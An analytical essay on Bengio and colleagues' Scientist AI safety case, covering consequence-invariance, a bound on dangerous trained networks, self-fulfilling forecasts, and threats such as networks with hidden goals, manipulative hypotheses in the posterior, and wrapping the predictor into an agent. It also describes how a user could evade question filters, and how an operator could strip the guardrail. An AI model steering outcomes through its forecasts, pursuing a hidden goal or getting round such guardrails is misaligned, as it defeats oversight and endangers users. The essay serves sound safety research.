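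Critics of the 2025 paper thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. For example, if a developer trains a network to classify chess moves by quality and someone then plays the moves it rates highest, the network becomes a chess player without any change to its weights. The critics also thought that a powerful system for generating hypotheses about the world would probably form hypotheses about itself, and so have some awareness of its own situation.

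The best defence of the distinction between an agent and a predictor is that only the agent's outputs depend on how people will react to them. Suppose a machine is vibrating, possibly because of a cracked shaft, and the foreman decides to do the opposite of whatever the AI recommends. An agent with the goal of keeping the machine running would change its recommendation, while an honest predictor would still give a cracked shaft the same probability.

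Some kinds of training push a network towards agency more strongly than others. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price, taking many actions a second, would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. Reinforcement learning on short tasks, as in current language models, pushes less strongly, and an objective that depends only on the outputs and a fixed dataset pushes less still. This makes an accidental agent less likely in the Scientist AI design, but the comparison doesn't show how much less likely. If planning helps a network to become skilled, a design that discourages planning may also need a larger network or more training to match its rivals, which could bring back some of the risk.

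### Training that ignores consequences

In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues try to bound the risk. Their central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may reward or penalise a Predictor for the actual or expected effects of its answers. The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, because training compares these predictions with the posterior, as it does all others.

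The formal version uses shuffles, which leave the past unchanged and swap future outcomes that have the same prior probability, such as heads and tails in tomorrow's coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if no shuffle changes its answers. One that gives heads a probability of 60% fails, because after the swap it would give 40%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior passes, because the data lie in the past, which a shuffle doesn't change, and the prior gives the swapped outcomes equal probability. A predictor that answers 50% to everything also passes, so passing doesn't show that a predictor is accurate.

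A network with random starting weights will almost certainly fail this test. The design therefore requires only that training treat a predictor and its shuffled version alike, for instance by giving them the same loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards particular outcomes would violate this condition. They leave open exactly how the formal condition relates to the requirement as stated in words.

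The paper's main example also shows why accuracy alone can't rule out steering. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and the true chance equals that forecast if it is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. (The inequality printed in the paper makes the chance one minus the forecast, but the discussion assumes this version.) A predictor could forecast 75% when the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% when it is to the right. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and the marker would drift to 10 and stay near it.

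A consequence-invariant predictor can't follow the steering rule, which gives 75% at both position 5 and position −5. Swapping left and right gives an equally probable future, so if the predictor forecasts 75% at position 5, it must forecast 25% at position −5.

The protection has limits, several of which the paper states. A predictor that steers the marker towards 0, or always pushes it away from 0, passes because its forecasts on the two sides already mirror each other. In a variant, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point, so all positions are interchangeable and the predictor can't steer towards any particular one. In general, the protection depends on how many shuffles exist and whether the system's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this. No shuffle can change an outcome that the past already determines.

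Real dangers may have few useful symmetries. For example, whether a company can still shut down its AI next year depends on thousands of facts, and there may be no equally probable mirror-image world in which the answer is reversed. The property is therefore more useful as a rule for designing the training process than as a guarantee about the trained network.

### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns the "guardrailed Predictor", which is the Predictor combined with a rule that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. The test for whether a network is dangerous compares the probability of harm if the guarded network is deployed with the probability of harm if the system never answers. Both probabilities come from the exact posterior, not from the network.

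Suppose the limit on the increase in log-odds is 1, and the posterior puts the risk of harm at 0.01% if the system never answers. A network that raises the risk to 0.02% increases the log-odds by 0.69 and is acceptable, while one that raises it to 0.1% increases them by 2.3 and is dangerous. The test leaves out any harm that the posterior doesn't predict.

Training is partly random, because it depends on the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe can produce many different networks. Bengio and colleagues sort these into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Two numbers then describe the danger:

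- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

The theorem states that at every step of training,

P(the network is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The table shows an invented case with three bands. Dangerous networks are counted per million networks in the same band.

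| Loss | Dangerous before training | Increase from training | Dangerous after training | Chance that training ends in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 times | 2 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | 5 times | 20 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 20 times | 40 | 60% |

Here R_shell is 4 in a million and C_bad is 20, so the bound is 80 in a million. The true probability, which is the average of the fourth column weighted by the fifth, is about 30 in a million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share with the worst increase, even though they occur in different bands.

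The proof is that no band has a dangerous share above C_bad × R_shell after training, so the average over the bands can't exceed it either. The bound is useful only if this product is small. If C_bad were 250,000 in this example, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Rewarding outcomes violates the formal condition | Argued |
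| The risk is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
| R_shell is small | Argued, with a proof for an idealised geometry |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

An appendix gives a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad. If training brings the network ever closer to the posterior, the guarded network becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. Developers always stop training before the network matches the posterior, and the theorem that uses C_bad is meant to cover the networks that training passes through before then.

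### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. A guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies to let this happen. If 1% of networks make any given error and the errors are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

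This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. They could easily share a cause. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery never harms anyone might approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of networks had learned this, the dangerous share would be about 1%.

Their second appendix states the argument geometrically. A network's errors form a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for every question it can answer, and only a few of those dimensions matter for a particular harm. If 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter and the errors point in a random direction, those 10 contain on average 1% of the total squared error. The chance that they contain at least 5% is about one in 5.7 million.

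Three corrections raise the estimated chance of harm. If 1,000 different patterns of error would cause the harm, the chance could rise to about one in 5,700. If training also makes dangerous networks 20 times more common, it could rise to about one in 280. The third correction allows for random starting weights that already favour harmful patterns. With many more dimensions, the uncorrected chance shrinks so quickly that these corrections hardly matter. But all of these estimates assume that the errors have no tendency to point in harmful directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if the errors do, dangerous networks can stop being rare.

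This is hard to check for low-loss bands, which matter most. A network with random weights almost never predicts well, so R_shell in those bands describes networks that no one is likely to see. A network that reached a low loss by luck may also work very differently inside from one that was trained to the same loss.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. That isn't enough to rule out a behaviour after training, because a randomly initialised network can't forecast the weather either, and training can produce one that does. The argument also depends on training rewarding good forecasts without favouring harm, which is what a small C_bad means. Bengio and colleagues defend this claim by pointing out that the training signal contains no information about which networks are dangerous.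 Training could favour dangerous networks only by accident, through some other property it rewards.

### What would count against the argument

Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many within one band of losses would refute the claim that they are rare. Such a result might reflect a large C_bad instead of a large R_shell, but either would undermine the bound.

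Finding no dangerous networks would be much less informative. If 1,000 independently trained networks were all safe, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of networks trained this way are dangerous. That bound is far from astronomically small, and training 1,000 leading models would be unaffordable. Testers would also need a substitute for the exact posterior, since it defines which networks are dangerous. The paper acknowledges that tests can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't establish it. It suggests using methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states.

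Researchers could test C_bad separately by taking networks with the same loss and checking whether anything that affects training, such as gradient size, predicts which ones behave dangerously on a stand-in task. A strong predictor would mean that training could favour dangerous networks without any explicit reward for harm.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose the Predictor forecasts whether the price of coffee will rise next month, and traders act on what it publishes. If it publishes a 20% chance of a rise, they sell, and the chance becomes 20%. If it publishes 50%, the chance becomes 50%, and if it publishes 90%, they buy and the chance becomes 90%. Each forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. The Predictor can't use evidence to choose which one to publish, because all three would be correct.

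If a system were trained on next month's results, publishing 90% would give it an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for 20% and 0.25 for 50%. Training would therefore reward it for pushing up the price of coffee, even though nobody gave it that goal.

The Scientist AI design separates the prediction from the choice. For each number the system might publish, the Predictor estimates the chance that the price of coffee will rise if that number is published. Each of these questions has a single correct answer. Ordinary code then looks for a number that equals the Predictor's estimate for it, and chooses among the matches by an explicit rule. Bengio and colleagues would allow a rule that prefers the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest choosing the one that commits least about the future, which here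 would presumably be 50%. People can audit the rule, but whoever writes it still influences the price.

Sometimes no forecast is correct once people have seen it. Suppose the engineer services a machine if the forecast risk of failure is at least 50%, which cuts the risk to 5%. Otherwise she runs it unserviced, and the risk is 70%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch. Here that is just under 50%, which is off by about 20 percentage points, while 50% would be off by 45. Given that forecast, the engineer would run the machine despite the 70% risk. If she would also run it without a forecast, the guardrail would not block the forecast, because publishing it adds no risk.

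The method also needs accurate answers about what effects unpublished forecasts would have if they were published. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, though traders may react differently from people in a small experiment.

An alternative in the 2025 paper is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This stops the forecast from affecting the outcome it predicts, but a market forecast would then describe a market that had not reacted to it. Also, if the data contradict the assumption that nobody saw the answer, that assumption has probability zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the system to reject questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises.

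### Goals inside the network

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce a network that contains a search process with a goal of its own. Such a network could perform well in training because doing so served that goal, and behave differently later. The worry applies to predictors too, because predicting something difficult involves deciding which considerations to examine, and this is a kind of planning. A general planner might therefore predict better than a collection of fixed habits.

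Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalises harmful errors whether they come from a hidden goal or from ordinary mistakes, because both require the network to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way. But the penalty may be too small to matter. Suppose the posterior gives an action a 50% chance of harm, and the network estimates 1%. Under the log score, this adds about 1.6 to the expected penalty for that question. If only one training question in a million is like this, the average loss rises by just 0.0000016. The design requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, but the decisive ones might still be a tiny share of those.

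The argument therefore relies on such networks being rare. A hidden goal is a good reason to doubt the calculation for the chatbot, because a single goal could coordinate thousands of errors, just as a single mistaken belief could. If networks that plan predict better, training will favour them. If they are also dangerous more often than other networks with the same loss, C_bad could be large. Bengio and colleagues recognise that properties such as capability and coherence could have this effect, but expect it to be limited.

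Another safeguard is that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which is meant to stop it from carrying a plan from one answer to the next. This would make long schemes harder but not impossible, because all its answers come from the same weights, and a goal stored there could influence them consistently. The context of a guardrail question may also include a history of earlier ones.

The Explainer's stated reasons might also reveal a hidden purpose, but only if the network expresses what it has learned.

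### Hypotheses that manipulate the user

In 2016, Paul Christiano raised a different worry, which Mark Xu later developed. Better training would not remove it, because it concerns the exact posterior. Under a prior that favours short programs, one such program might describe a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could work out that people elsewhere use such a prior to make decisions. They could then arrange for part of their universe to reproduce our data exactly, until a false prediction would give them influence over us.

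If this program were shorter than any honest description of our world, it would get more weight in the posterior. Suppose it had 99% of the posterior and predicted that a disastrous action was safe, while an honest theory with the other 1% gave a 90% chance of disaster. The average probability of disaster would be 0.9%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1% would allow the action. The safety theorem would not reveal the problem, because its definition of danger uses the same posterior.

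Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, which sharply lowers a theory's prior. This reply works well against a theory that adds an agent to an otherwise honest one. It is weaker against Christiano's version, in which the beings arise from simple laws and need no separate description. A program that simulates their universe still has to specify where in it to read the predictions, and nobody has shown whether that program would be longer or shorter than an honest one.

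Their other reply is that scheming takes computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. This is probably the stronger reply in practice, since no network could simulate a whole universe in which life evolves. They nevertheless write that this threat needs more research.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without acting like one. If such a model dominated the posterior, people could find it by asking for explanations, and the estimated risk should rise. This works if the hypothesis openly predicts harm, but a manipulative hypothesis would predict that the harmful action was safe. A guardrail that used the worst plausible hypothesis would then be more robust than one that used the average, as long as a hypothesis that correctly predicted the harm still counted as plausible.

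### Choosing the next model by its results

A developer could train the Predictor without any reward for consequences and then reintroduce one by choosing between finished versions. Suppose the developer releases several versions and keeps the one whose forecasts proved most accurate. In the coffee market, a version that published 90% would tend to score better than one that published 50%. The developer would then unintentionally select for influence over the price.

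Bengio and colleagues forbid this and allow developers to compare versions only on fixed data. Developers may record what happened after a release and add it to the dataset for a later training run, as another observation to be explained.

The rule would be hard to follow completely. A responsible company would withdraw a version that caused an accident, and over time this would favour versions whose harm goes unnoticed. How much this matters depends on how rare dangerous versions are. Choosing one of 1,000 independently trained versions can raise the probability of getting a dangerous one by at most a factor of 1,000. A probability of 10^−20,000 would remain negligible, but a probability of one in 10,000 could rise to about 10%. The theorem covers one training run, not a series in which each release changes the world that the next dataset describes.

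### Turning the predictor into an agent

A Predictor with no goals can become part of a system that has goals. A user could list many possible actions and ask for the probability that each will achieve some goal. A simple program could then carry out the action most likely to succeed, add the result to the next question and repeat. The user supplies the goal, the program supplies the affordances and the Predictor supplies the intelligence, so the combined system meets all three conditions for dangerous agency. Bengio and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and noted that a user might build such a system by accident.

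Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system and reject questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. A user could get around the rule on questions by describing 1,000 procedures and asking how likely each one is to produce the drug, without mentioning a chemist. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from a second copy of the system, which is supposed to estimate harm and block harmful questions.

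LawZero itself intends to build agents this way, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this is the next step after the guardrail. One network would estimate both the chance that an action succeeds and the chance that it does harm. Training would keep the agent from choosing actions whose harm estimates are unreliable. Bengio said the mathematics used for the Predictor can provide the same kind of guarantee for such an agent. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues does not include that result and excludes agents built on the Predictor from its scope.

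None of this protects against an operator who has a copy of the Predictor and removes the guardrail. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could do this. He concluded that technical safety is not enough and called for international agreements on how countries develop advanced AI and who controls it.
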